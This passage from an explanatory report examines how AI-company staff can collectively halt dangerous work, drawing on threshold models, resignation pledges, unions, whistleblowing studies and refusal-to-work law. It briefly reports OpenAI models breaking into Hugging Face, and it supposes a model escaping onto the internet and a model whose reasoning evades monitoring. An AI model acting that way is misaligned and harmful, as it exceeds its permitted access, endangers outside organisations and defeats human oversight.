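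An employer that wants its staff to stop dangerous work can adopt several of these practices. It can extend its simulations past the first objection, so that people practise what they will do when a director calls them in alone or moves them to another project. It can write down its limits and the words staff can use to invoke them, and let an objector bring a colleague to any meeting about the stop. It can name deputies for everyone with the power to stop work, so that removing one person does not end the stop. The deputies need the same information and must not owe their position to the manager who wants to restart.

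Affinity groups are harder for management to create. A company can put people in teams and give them time to talk, but it cannot order them to trust one another, and staff may not speak openly in a group that their manager has chosen. McAdam's results suggest starting with people who already know each other. Three or four colleagues could agree to check on one another during a dispute, and one of them could stay out of it to keep records and help the others with practical matters at home.

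An employer can promise to keep paying an objector while it looks into a stop, and can pay for independent legal advice. But the promise is least reliable when the employer wants the stop to end, which is when the objector needs it most. Norwegian teachers did not depend on the government for their hardship money, and staff who expect a serious conflict with their employer need a fund that it cannot freeze. They would have to set up the fund before the conflict, with rules about who qualifies, because a collection after the first dismissal comes too late to reassure people who are deciding whether to join.

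In the workplace equivalent of jail solidarity, no objector would accept a private assurance, a transfer or a settlement until the others had heard and discussed the offer. Only staff can organise this, because management cannot credibly run an arrangement meant to stop it from dealing with people one at a time. Whether colleagues would keep to it depends partly on how many join, which is the problem that conditional pledges and strikes are meant to solve.

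## Pledges, unions and threats to resign together

Many people will refuse only if others do too, like the Norwegian teacher who rang Holmboe before posting his letter. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be refusing before he or she will join. Pledges, unions and threats to resign together are all ways to assure people that enough others will act.

### How a refusal spreads or stalls

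The idea comes from the sociologist Granovetter's (1978) *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, which describes 100 people in a square who might start a riot, though he meant the model to cover strikes as well. Suppose the 100 people are employees deciding whether to refuse dangerous work, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must refuse before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 refuses without waiting for anyone, which satisfies the person with a threshold of 1. Those two refusals satisfy the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 refuse.

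If the second person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first person still refuses, but nobody will join a single colleague, so the refusal ends there. An outsider would think the first workforce was rebellious and the second was loyal apart from one troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Both results follow from the same rule. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r is refusing now, the share refusing at the next step is F(r), and the refusal stops growing when F(r) = r. The outcome can be just as sensitive to small changes when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, about four people in 100 end up refusing if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone does if it is 13.

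A person's threshold depends on what they stand to lose as well as how strongly they feel. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than colleagues with it. A manager therefore cannot conclude that nobody agrees with an objector just because nobody has joined them.

Real people do not follow their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person some chance of joining early or dropping out. In one version, a person whose threshold was one percentage point above the current level joined 45% of the time, and a person ten points short joined 12% of the time. This made outcomes more predictable, especially in larger groups, because somebody usually joined before their threshold was reached. But these are simulations, and a small team facing a launch the next morning cannot wait for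 someone to join early.

### What a conditional pledge adds

A conditional pledge is a promise to refuse that binds its signers only once a stated number have signed. Suppose organisers offer one to the second workforce, where the refusal stalled at one person, and set the number at 40. Exactly 40 people have thresholds of 39 or lower. Each of them can sign safely, because the pledge will either lapse or bind 39 others too. Once these 40 refuse, the person with a threshold of 40 joins, then the person with a threshold of 41, and so on until all 100 have stopped work. The pledge works without changing anyone's mind about the danger, because nobody has to be the second person to refuse.

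The table shows how many of 100 people end up refusing in each of five groups. A pledge fills only if at least the stated number of people have thresholds below that number.

| Thresholds in the group | No pledge | Pledge that binds at 40 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One person at each level from 0 to 99 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with the 1 changed to 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone at 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Bell curve, average 25, standard deviation 12 | About 4 | About 100 |
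| Two people at each level from 50 to 99 | 0 | 0 |

In the second group, a pledge requiring three signatures would have been enough. The third group, an example from Macy and Evtushenko, is eager to act but has nobody to go first. In the last group, everyone wants more company than 40 signatures would guarantee. A pledge requiring all 100 would work there, but it could fail if one person refused to sign. Organisers seldom know people's thresholds, so they have to guess.

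Real campaigns also publish targets. A Meta employee trying to organise colleagues told Tech Policy Press that they needed 500 people to sign up to be recognised as a union. Hesitant colleagues can see from a target like this how many others they can expect to act alongside.

A published count also creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that 40 people have signed, knows that the others know it, and so on. Private agreement, like that among Thiokol's engineers on their muted line, doesn't create this shared knowledge.

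### Counter-offers and false signatures

Granovetter's simplest version assumes that nobody who joins ever drops out. Suppose instead that all 100 employees have stopped work, and then the person with a threshold of 10 accepts a private offer from management. The person with a threshold of 99 now has only 98 companions and goes back to work. The person with a threshold of 98 follows, and so on until only ten people are still refusing. A signature from someone who never meant to refuse could have the same effect.

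This is a worst case, because each person in that group has exactly as much company as they need. In the bell-curve group, about 88 people could sign a pledge that required 40 signatures, so a few defections would do no harm. Organisers can create a similar margin by asking for more signatures than most signers need. People may also stay with the group out of loyalty after their original condition is no longer met, as the Norwegian prisoners did when guards offered to end their punishment.

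The model also counts every refusal equally, but an employer may care far more about losing its chief scientist than about losing 20 recent recruits. It can buy off the people it needs most. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, three years after selling it their company. Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

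### Writing a resignation pledge

A proposal posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 would have staff at an AI company promise to resign if the company crossed agreed red lines. Many employees already have such limits in mind, but one person's threat to leave is unlikely to change a company's policy. The pledge would replace hundreds of slightly different private limits with one shared text, so management could see how many people it would lose.

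The wording of a pledge is the hardest part. "I will resign if the company stops taking safety seriously" leaves signers to argue about whether it has. A more precise version might be "I will resign if the company begins training a larger model after its own tests place the current one in the highest risk category, unless an outside evaluator has confirmed that the safeguards work." Managers could still get round this by postponing the tests, calling the new run an experiment, or choosing an undemanding evaluator. They could also rewrite the risk categories, which signers could guard against by quoting in the pledge the company's rules as they stood on the day of signing.

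Signers also have to set their red lines at the right point. Hardly anyone would give up a career over a minor breach, so management won't believe a threat to resign over one. But if signers wait for a disaster, their resignations will come too late to prevent it.

A trustee outside the company could collect the signatures in confidence. Each signer would send proof of employment to the trustee, who would check that nobody had signed twice and publish the total without the names. Encryption could reduce the need to trust one person. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, for example, was designed to alert a lawyer only after several people had named the same attacker. But colleagues who do not know who else has signed cannot support one another, so the trustee could give the signers each other's names when the pledge takes effect.

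The signers must also agree on who decides whether the company has crossed a line. The trustee could decide, but an outsider may lack the necessary information, which staff may have promised to keep confidential. A vote of the signers would draw on better knowledge but give them a chance to talk themselves out of leaving. They could instead name a small panel in advance and agree that, if the company withholds the facts, the panel will treat the line as crossed. Without that rule, the company could put the burden of proof on its critics, as happened to Thiokol's engineers.

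AI researchers can lose a lot of money by resigning, because many hold unvested shares, which they forfeit if they leave too early. If 40 signers each stood to lose $1 million, a fund to cover their losses would need $40 million. Researchers on employer-sponsored visas may also have to leave the country. Under the American H-1B scheme for skilled workers, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor. Some non-profits can sponsor workers outside the annual limit on these visas, but they would have to find genuine work for dozens of researchers at once.

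The proposal's writer doubted that a formal union could solve these problems. American law requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over pay and working conditions but generally not over business strategy, and it does not cover supervisors. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, replied that much of this was too pessimistic, and he persuaded the writer that a union was possible. A union could at least negotiate visa help, protection for unvested shares and a requirement that the company have good cause for dismissals.

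Signers of a pledge could also threaten something less final than resignation, by promising to refuse a named task and to resign only if the company went ahead without them. People who resign lose their influence over their employer, and if the most cautious staff leave, those who remain will be less cautious on the whole.

### Two threats that changed a decision

In March 2004 several senior officials at the US Justice Department prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme. Under it, the National Security Agency had been collecting communications without court warrants since 2001. President George W. Bush had to renew the programme about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general had certified that it was lawful. Jack Goldsmith, the head of the office that gives the government legal advice, had concluded that parts of it lacked an adequate legal basis. Attorney General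 John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the programme. On 10 March two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he also refused.

Bush renewed the programme the next day without the department's approval. Comey wrote a resignation letter, and Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, also prepared to resign. Comey later told the Senate that Ashcroft's chief of staff had asked him to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. On 12 March Bush met Comey and Mueller separately and agreed to let the department make the changes it thought the law required.

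Bush ordered changes within a week. By the end of March the officials had got the agency to stop its bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacted whom). The collection resumed in July, only after a secret court authorised it. Other parts of the programme continued in a revised form, and the public did not learn of the warrantless surveillance until December 2005.

The officials had made no formal pledge. They were few and knew one another, and they were refusing to call something legal when judging its legality was their job. Bush could not easily replace them in an election year without the public asking why they had left. He later wrote that he had thought of 1973, when President Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

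A much larger threat succeeded at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. By 22 November Altman was returning, and three of those four directors, including Sutskever, were leaving the board.

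Employees faced few of the usual obstacles to a mass resignation. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so leaving looked unusually safe. Employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale, which the dismissal had put in doubt. As the number threatening to resign rose, anyone who sided with the board had to contradict almost everyone else, like the student in Asch's conformity experiments.

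The board had not called a safety stop, and an outside law firm later concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. But the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was one of the main checks on OpenAI's management, and staff overturned its decision in five days. A board that tried to halt a profitable product could face the same revolt. The directors had also given staff only a vague reason for dismissing Altman, so employees had little to weigh against their shares and their loyalty to him.

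Staff could make a pledge harder to misuse in this way by tying it to named dangers rather than to a person, and by agreeing to hear the other side's evidence before the pledge takes effect. Directors who expect to overrule a popular executive also need allies among the staff beforehand.

### Google staff lose ground

Google employees won the best-known victory over an AI contract in 2018. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. According to Lovely, Palantir took over the work, so the project continued without Google.

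Later protests achieved less. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its explicit pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In early 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's limits on military use in the letter "We Will Not Be Divided". Soon afterwards Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

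Close to 600 employees signed a letter against that deal, and the number later grew to around 1,000. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the letter had less effect than the Maven petition. Rivals had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would only put it at a disadvantage. Layoffs had made staff more cautious. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some employees did not know about the letter.

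That last change would matter a great deal in Granovetter's model, because people can respond only to refusals they know about. A company that limits communication between staff can stop a protest from spreading without changing anyone's opinion. Fewer signatures in 2026 therefore do not prove that fewer employees objected.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Some staff at Google DeepMind's London office turned to a union instead. According to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed seeking recognition in a vote. The figure covers only union members, who are likely to be keener on a union than their colleagues. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates the vote to April 2026, although the news came out in May. An employee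 told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each.

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the staff's demands. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI, restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools, and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

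Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) points out that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. A union may therefore find it easier to negotiate a right to refuse certain projects, which looks more like a working condition, than the cancellation of a military contract.

An individual right to refuse would spare people from doing work they consider wrong, but it might not stop the work. At the water utility in Havinga's study, operators found it easy to hand over a job because someone else would finish it. If DeepMind could reassign a project in the same way, the project would go ahead without the objector. The right can stop work only if many people with scarce skills use it at once.

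DeepMind staff have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue making minor updates. Lovely quotes a report that they would do this without being detected. Secrecy would make it harder for managers to single people out, but colleagues cannot join a refusal they do not know about, and managers may blame slow progress on ordinary research difficulties. Announcing the strike would avoid both problems but put the strikers at greater risk.

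By December 2026 the union still lacked recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that voluntary talks failed and that on 12 November the two unions involved asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Kelly's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (2026) reports that another union, Prospect, had meanwhile reached an agreement that lets it speak to Google's employees across the UK.

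On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 staff and hoped more than half would take part. They still wanted any agreement to include a right to refuse. A recognised union would give staff a standing organisation, so they would not have to gather new signatures for each dispute, but it would still have to persuade Google to grant the right to refuse.

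### "Pacing the Frontier" and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at that time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

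The statement's modest wording helped it attract signatures. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises it for saying about as much as it could while still attracting so many prominent signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's dangers, complained in a response quoted there that it was "softpedaling" the risk of human extinction. By a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 kept their names off the public list.

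These numbers do not measure how many people would stop work. Signers promised nothing, and a chief executive who asks for government help to slow everyone down has not agreed to slow down alone. But employees now know that more than a thousand others, including some of their bosses, publicly want the option of a slowdown, so they are less likely to feel that they hold a fringe view when they raise the subject in a meeting.

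Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September prompted more organising. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Fortune (2026) reported that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported some of his claims. Staff at several companies used encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do, and some asked executives to pause development, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times.

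That week a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin urged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. By November the Coalition was supporting employees who wanted to organise and looking into ways to do more, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. Neither the Coalition's announced aims nor "Pacing the Frontier" is a conditional pledge, because neither commits a stated number of people to refuse anything.

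Staff pressure had grown further by the end of the year. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarises an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen sources and found researchers and executives divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of a later Axios article, reports that Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The article does not say whether employees caused the delay. It notes that the companies' calls for regulation had produced no new laws.

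### How much leverage researchers have

Astral Codex Ten argues that AI researchers are in a much stronger position than most workers because they are hard to replace, and that this protects them better than labour law does. A café chain can replace striking staff, but few people can do frontier research, so a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of its best researchers threatened to leave.

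High pay suggests that AI companies depend on some of their staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also claim to have helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it in several states. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks companies fear losing the people they need if staff come to see their employer as the villain.

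The changes that Curi credits to researchers may have other explanations. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to the growing capabilities of its technology, and Curi's sources said that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which suggests that scarcity does not protect everyone. None of the changes required a company to abandon a model or a major contract. Lovely believes that researchers have great power, but does not expect them to turn their employers away from the goal of automating human work.

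Researchers with scarce skills also lose more money by leaving, because the people a company most needs usually have the most unvested shares. A rival would gladly hire many of those who resigned, which makes a resignation more damaging to the employer, but they might then do the same work elsewhere.

Agreements between staff at different companies could address the argument that a rival will build a model anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's example, OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and argue that Anthropic will build it if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build it. A conditional pledge could set a minimum number of signatories for each company, so that nobody had to refuse the work until enough people at rival companies had also signed. The essay concedes that such agreements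 may be borderline legal under competition law, and that companies outside the agreement could still build the model.

Automation could reduce researchers' leverage, whatever pledges they make. Nolan notes Anthropic's report in June that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase. Writing code is only part of research, and a company may depend heavily on the people who choose experiments and judge the results. But once AI systems can do most of that work too, managers will have less reason to fear a walkout. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin as early as 2027, while Lovely expects full automation of AI research to take longer than the most optimistic forecasts predict.

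A pledge to resign when AI can automate research would therefore take effect just as the company stopped needing its signers. They would have more influence if they pledged to resign at an earlier point, such as when the company lets AI systems choose and run major experiments without human approval. But the evidence of danger would be weaker at that stage, so fewer colleagues might sign.

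## Retaliation, whistleblowing and the legal right to refuse

Pledges and unions help when enough colleagues join. Someone who calls a stop alone, or warns a regulator after managers have lifted one, depends on how the employer reacts and what a court might do later. Most laws on refusing dangerous work protect people who fear for their own safety or a colleague's, so they offer little protection to an AI researcher who fears for the public.

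### How people decide to report

In 1985 the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. This definition includes a worker who tells her own boss and one who reports a practice that breaks no law. Many statutes are narrower about both who must receive the report and what it must concern.

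In Near and Miceli's account, people make several judgements before they report wrongdoing. Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a colleague has ended a safety test early. She may assume that he had a good reason, think the missing runs too few to matter, or expect the head of testing to deal with it. If she rules all that out, she still has to consider whether a report would change anything and how it might harm her. Legal protection reduces only the harm to her. It can't help if she never saw much danger in ending the test early, just as most pilots who land from unstable approaches don't see much danger in doing so.

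The organisation then has to decide whether to end the practice and how to treat the person who reported it. Near and Miceli expect it to resist change more when it depends on the practice, and to listen more to a whistleblower it cannot easily replace. Even a respected engineer would therefore find it hard to complain about a safety test that a company must pass before launching a product.

Most people who report wrongdoing do so inside their organisation first. When A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants for a study published in 2008, more than 95% of those who had reported wrongdoing had first told someone in their own agency. A manager can fix a problem within hours and may know of an innocent explanation. Going outside can breach a confidentiality agreement and looks disloyal to colleagues, so people tend to do it only after their employer has ignored them.

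The law does not always protect employees who raise concerns only within their organisation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial misconduct, protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Paul Somers had complained only to his managers before the company dismissed him, so the provision did not cover him.

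### What people say they would do

In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Personal traits, working conditions and the nature of the wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had done so. Studies of intention usually describe a clear case of wrongdoing and ask participants what they would do, so participants have no doubts to resolve and do not risk losing their jobs.

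*To Defy or Not to Defy* (Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, 2012) showed how large the gap can be between what people say they would do and what people do. At a Dutch university, an experimenter asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends for a study of sensory deprivation. He told them that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, and that the message must not mention this. Students could refuse, and could also report him to a research ethics committee. The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do.

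| Response | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The students had no salary at stake and could report the experimenter without ever meeting him again. So when nearly all staff say in a survey that they would stop unsafe work, their employer learns little about what they will do.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that working conditions were the best predictors of retaliation. People with supportive supervisors suffered less retaliation, and people who reported outside the organisation suffered more. Neither result proves causation. A supervisor may support a report because it is minor, and people often report externally because their employer has already treated them badly.

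Support still matters for practical reasons. A colleague who saw the same test end early can confirm it, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss the report as one person's grudge. A supervisor can take the complaint to senior managers under their own name and refuse to sign a sudden bad appraisal. When the supervisor is the problem, the employee needs someone else with similar authority.

### How often employers retaliate

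Estimates of retaliation vary enormously, mostly because researchers have asked different people about different things.

| Study | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2008) | Australian public servants who had reported wrongdoing | 22% said managers or colleagues treated them badly |
| US Merit Systems Protection Board (2010 survey) | Federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report | About a third perceived reprisals or threats |
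| Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2020 survey) | American employees who said they had reported misconduct | 79% said they suffered retaliation |
| Rothschild and Miethe (1999) | Whistleblowers whom the researchers sought out | 69% lost their jobs or had to retire |

Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe looked for people already known as whistleblowers, a group that seldom includes those whose boss thanked them and fixed the problem. Their figure therefore applies to disputes that had already become serious. The Australian survey is biased in the opposite direction because it went to people who still worked for the agencies, so it missed anyone who had already lost a job for reporting.

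The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found a retaliation rate of 21% in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have become almost four times as common in seven years. Changes in who answered and in what they counted as retaliation could explain much of the rise, and the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for any survey about work. People who resolved a concern in a short conversation may also not think of it as reporting misconduct, which would push the rate up.

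Probably a fifth to a third of those who report inside a large organisation feel they suffered for it, and the risk seems much higher in a drawn-out public conflict. These figures reflect perceptions, and some respondents may have blamed their report for a setback that would have happened anyway. The perceptions still matter, because people act on them when deciding whether to call a stop.

### What nuclear plants are supposed to do

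In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, set out its expectations for a "safety conscious work environment". Employees should feel free to raise safety concerns, and the plant should review each one promptly, rank it by importance and tell the employee the outcome.

A worker who finds a faulty valve normally tells a supervisor or files a report in the plant's corrective action system, where other staff grade it and track the repair. If the supervisor is part of the problem, the worker can go to an employee concerns programme, whose investigators sit outside the chain of command and can keep names confidential. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also takes complaints directly and posts inspectors at each site, so no single manager can block every route.

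The NRC's 2005 guidance also suggests that senior managers review serious personnel decisions before they take effect. If a supervisor wants to dismiss an engineer, the reviewers check whether the engineer has recently raised a concern, whether the supervisor has documented the stated reason, and whether others who did the same thing kept their jobs. They also consider how colleagues will interpret the dismissal, because even a fair one can frighten people into silence if nobody explains it. The company may need to address that fear separately.

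Under federal law, a worker dismissed in retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can separately fine the plant. If a company's staff seem afraid to speak up, the commission can also write to the company and require a plan to fix the problem, without first proving retaliation.

### Failure and repair at Millstone

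The NRC wrote its 1996 policy while one of its worst cases was unfolding. Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer, found that during refuelling the company was moving all of one reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool much sooner than the safety analysis allowed. He tried for about two years to get the company to act, then went to the NRC, where some staff had known about the practice for years. In March 1996 TIME put Galatis and a colleague, George Betancourt, on its cover.

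By the end of that month, all three reactors were shut. An NRC review later that year found that Millstone had for years been intolerant of dissent and had discouraged staff from asking questions. Before allowing a restart, the NRC required the company to make engineering repairs, produce a plan for handling employees' concerns, and pay an outside firm, Little Harbor Consultants, to monitor it and report publicly.

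John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka, in *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* (2001), describe how new managers tried to win back trust. They met staff in small groups, rebuilt the employee concerns programme and set up a panel of employees to oversee it. The effort nearly failed in 1997, when managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about work on valves. The company investigated, admitted it had handled the dismissals badly, and created an executive board to review such decisions beforehand. The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never ran again.

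Millstone's owners could not sell electricity from the reactors until the regulator was satisfied, so the case is weak evidence that a company would make the same changes voluntarily. It does show that an employer can repair trust within about two years when outsiders check the work, and that admitting a wrongful dismissal can help.

Good reporting channels also can't make people see a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Staff had recorded acid deposits there for years, and managers had put off a proper inspection. People had got used to the evidence, much as they had at NASA.

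### When one American worker may refuse

The main American rule on refusing dangerous work is a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12. It starts from the position that workers have no general right to walk off a job because it might be unsafe. An employer may not punish a refusal, however, if all of these conditions hold:

- the worker refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative;
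- a reasonable person in the same position would see a real danger of death or serious injury;
- there is too little time to get help from a safety inspector;
- the worker has, where possible, asked the employer to remove the danger and failed to get it done.

The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later a foreman ordered Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell onto the same screen. When they refused, he sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

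The justices unanimously sided with the men but stressed the regulation's limits. It doesn't let workers order the employer to fix the hazard or clear the area, and it doesn't guarantee pay for the time they refuse to work. A worker whose refusal is later found unreasonable can lose his job. He also has only 30 days to complain, and he cannot sue on his own if the Labor Department decides not to.

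The rule would not protect an AI researcher whose manager orders her to start a training run that she believes could let a model escape onto the internet. Even if she is right, the danger is to hospitals and companies elsewhere. She fails the first condition because she is not at risk of serious injury at her desk.

### Walking out together

American workers who refuse as a group have broader rights. On a bitterly cold morning in January 1959, the furnace broke down at a Baltimore machine shop. The foreman remarked that if the men had any guts they would go home, and the company dismissed the seven who did. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the dismissals were illegal, although the men had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving. The law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not their decision to walk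 out is reasonable.

A single ally can therefore strengthen an objector's legal position as well as her resolve. But the protest must concern working conditions. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that applies this law, ruled that the law did not protect two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The Board reasoned that they had been worried about the patients rather than their own conditions. Researchers who walk out because a model threatens the public could be denied protection for the same reason. They would have a stronger claim if they also objected to something in their own jobs, such as an order to falsify a test result or a threat to discipline anyone who reports one.

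People can lose their jobs even in a protected strike. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire permanent replacements for strikers and need not dismiss them when the strike ends. The strikers legally remain employees and get preference when a vacancy arises, but they may wait a long time. If they are striking over the employer's own unfair labour practice, however, they can demand their jobs back. The *Mackay* rule is a greater threat to support staff who might join a strike than to researchers whom nobody can replace.

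A union contract may also forbid strikes. Under a 1947 law, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous" conditions are not striking, so the ban does not apply to them. But in *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest fear of it.

### Whose danger counts

Canadian workers have stronger protection during a dispute. Under Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act, a worker can refuse work if she has reason to believe that a machine or the condition of the workplace endangers her or another worker. The employer must investigate with a worker representative present. If she still has reasonable grounds to object, a government inspector decides. Until then, the employer cannot give the job to anyone else without telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it.

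That last rule stops a manager from quietly handing the task to someone who knows less. Ontario also lets two trained members of a workplace safety committee, one representing workers and one representing management, jointly order the employer to stop work in certain dangerous circumstances. This comes closer to a legal power to call a safety stop, though it also depends on danger to a worker.

British law goes further, because the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect himself "or other persons" from what he reasonably believes is serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef said his employer had dismissed him for refusing to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, and the appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. Google DeepMind's staff in London might be able to rely on this, but they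 would have to show that the danger was imminent, which would be difficult with a model that might help someone build a weapon next year.

Congress has extended American refusal rights to public dangers in some industries.

| Law | Whose danger counts | Main condition for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| US general workplace rule | The worker | Real danger of death or serious injury, and no time to call an inspector |
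| US trucking law | The worker or the public | Reasonable fear of serious injury from an unsafe vehicle, after asking for a repair |
| US nuclear law | No personal danger needed | The practice breaks nuclear law, and the worker has told the employer so |
| Ontario | The worker or another worker | Reason to believe that the work is dangerous |
| Britain | The worker or other people | Reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger |

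The trucking and nuclear laws show that legislators can protect people who refuse work because it endangers others. But both industries have detailed safety rules, so a court can compare a truck's brakes or a reactor with a standard, and no such standard exists for most dangers from AI.

Legal protection may also do less than legislators hope. In *Can Laws Protect Whistle-Blowers?* (1999), Miceli, Near and colleagues compared surveys of US federal employees from 1980, 1983 and 1992, a period in which Congress strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Employees who saw wrongdoing became more likely to report it, but reports of retaliation also increased. Other things changed in those years, so the surveys cannot show that the laws failed, but they give no reason to think that a law alone makes reporting safe.

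### California's law for frontier AI companies

Ordinary American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

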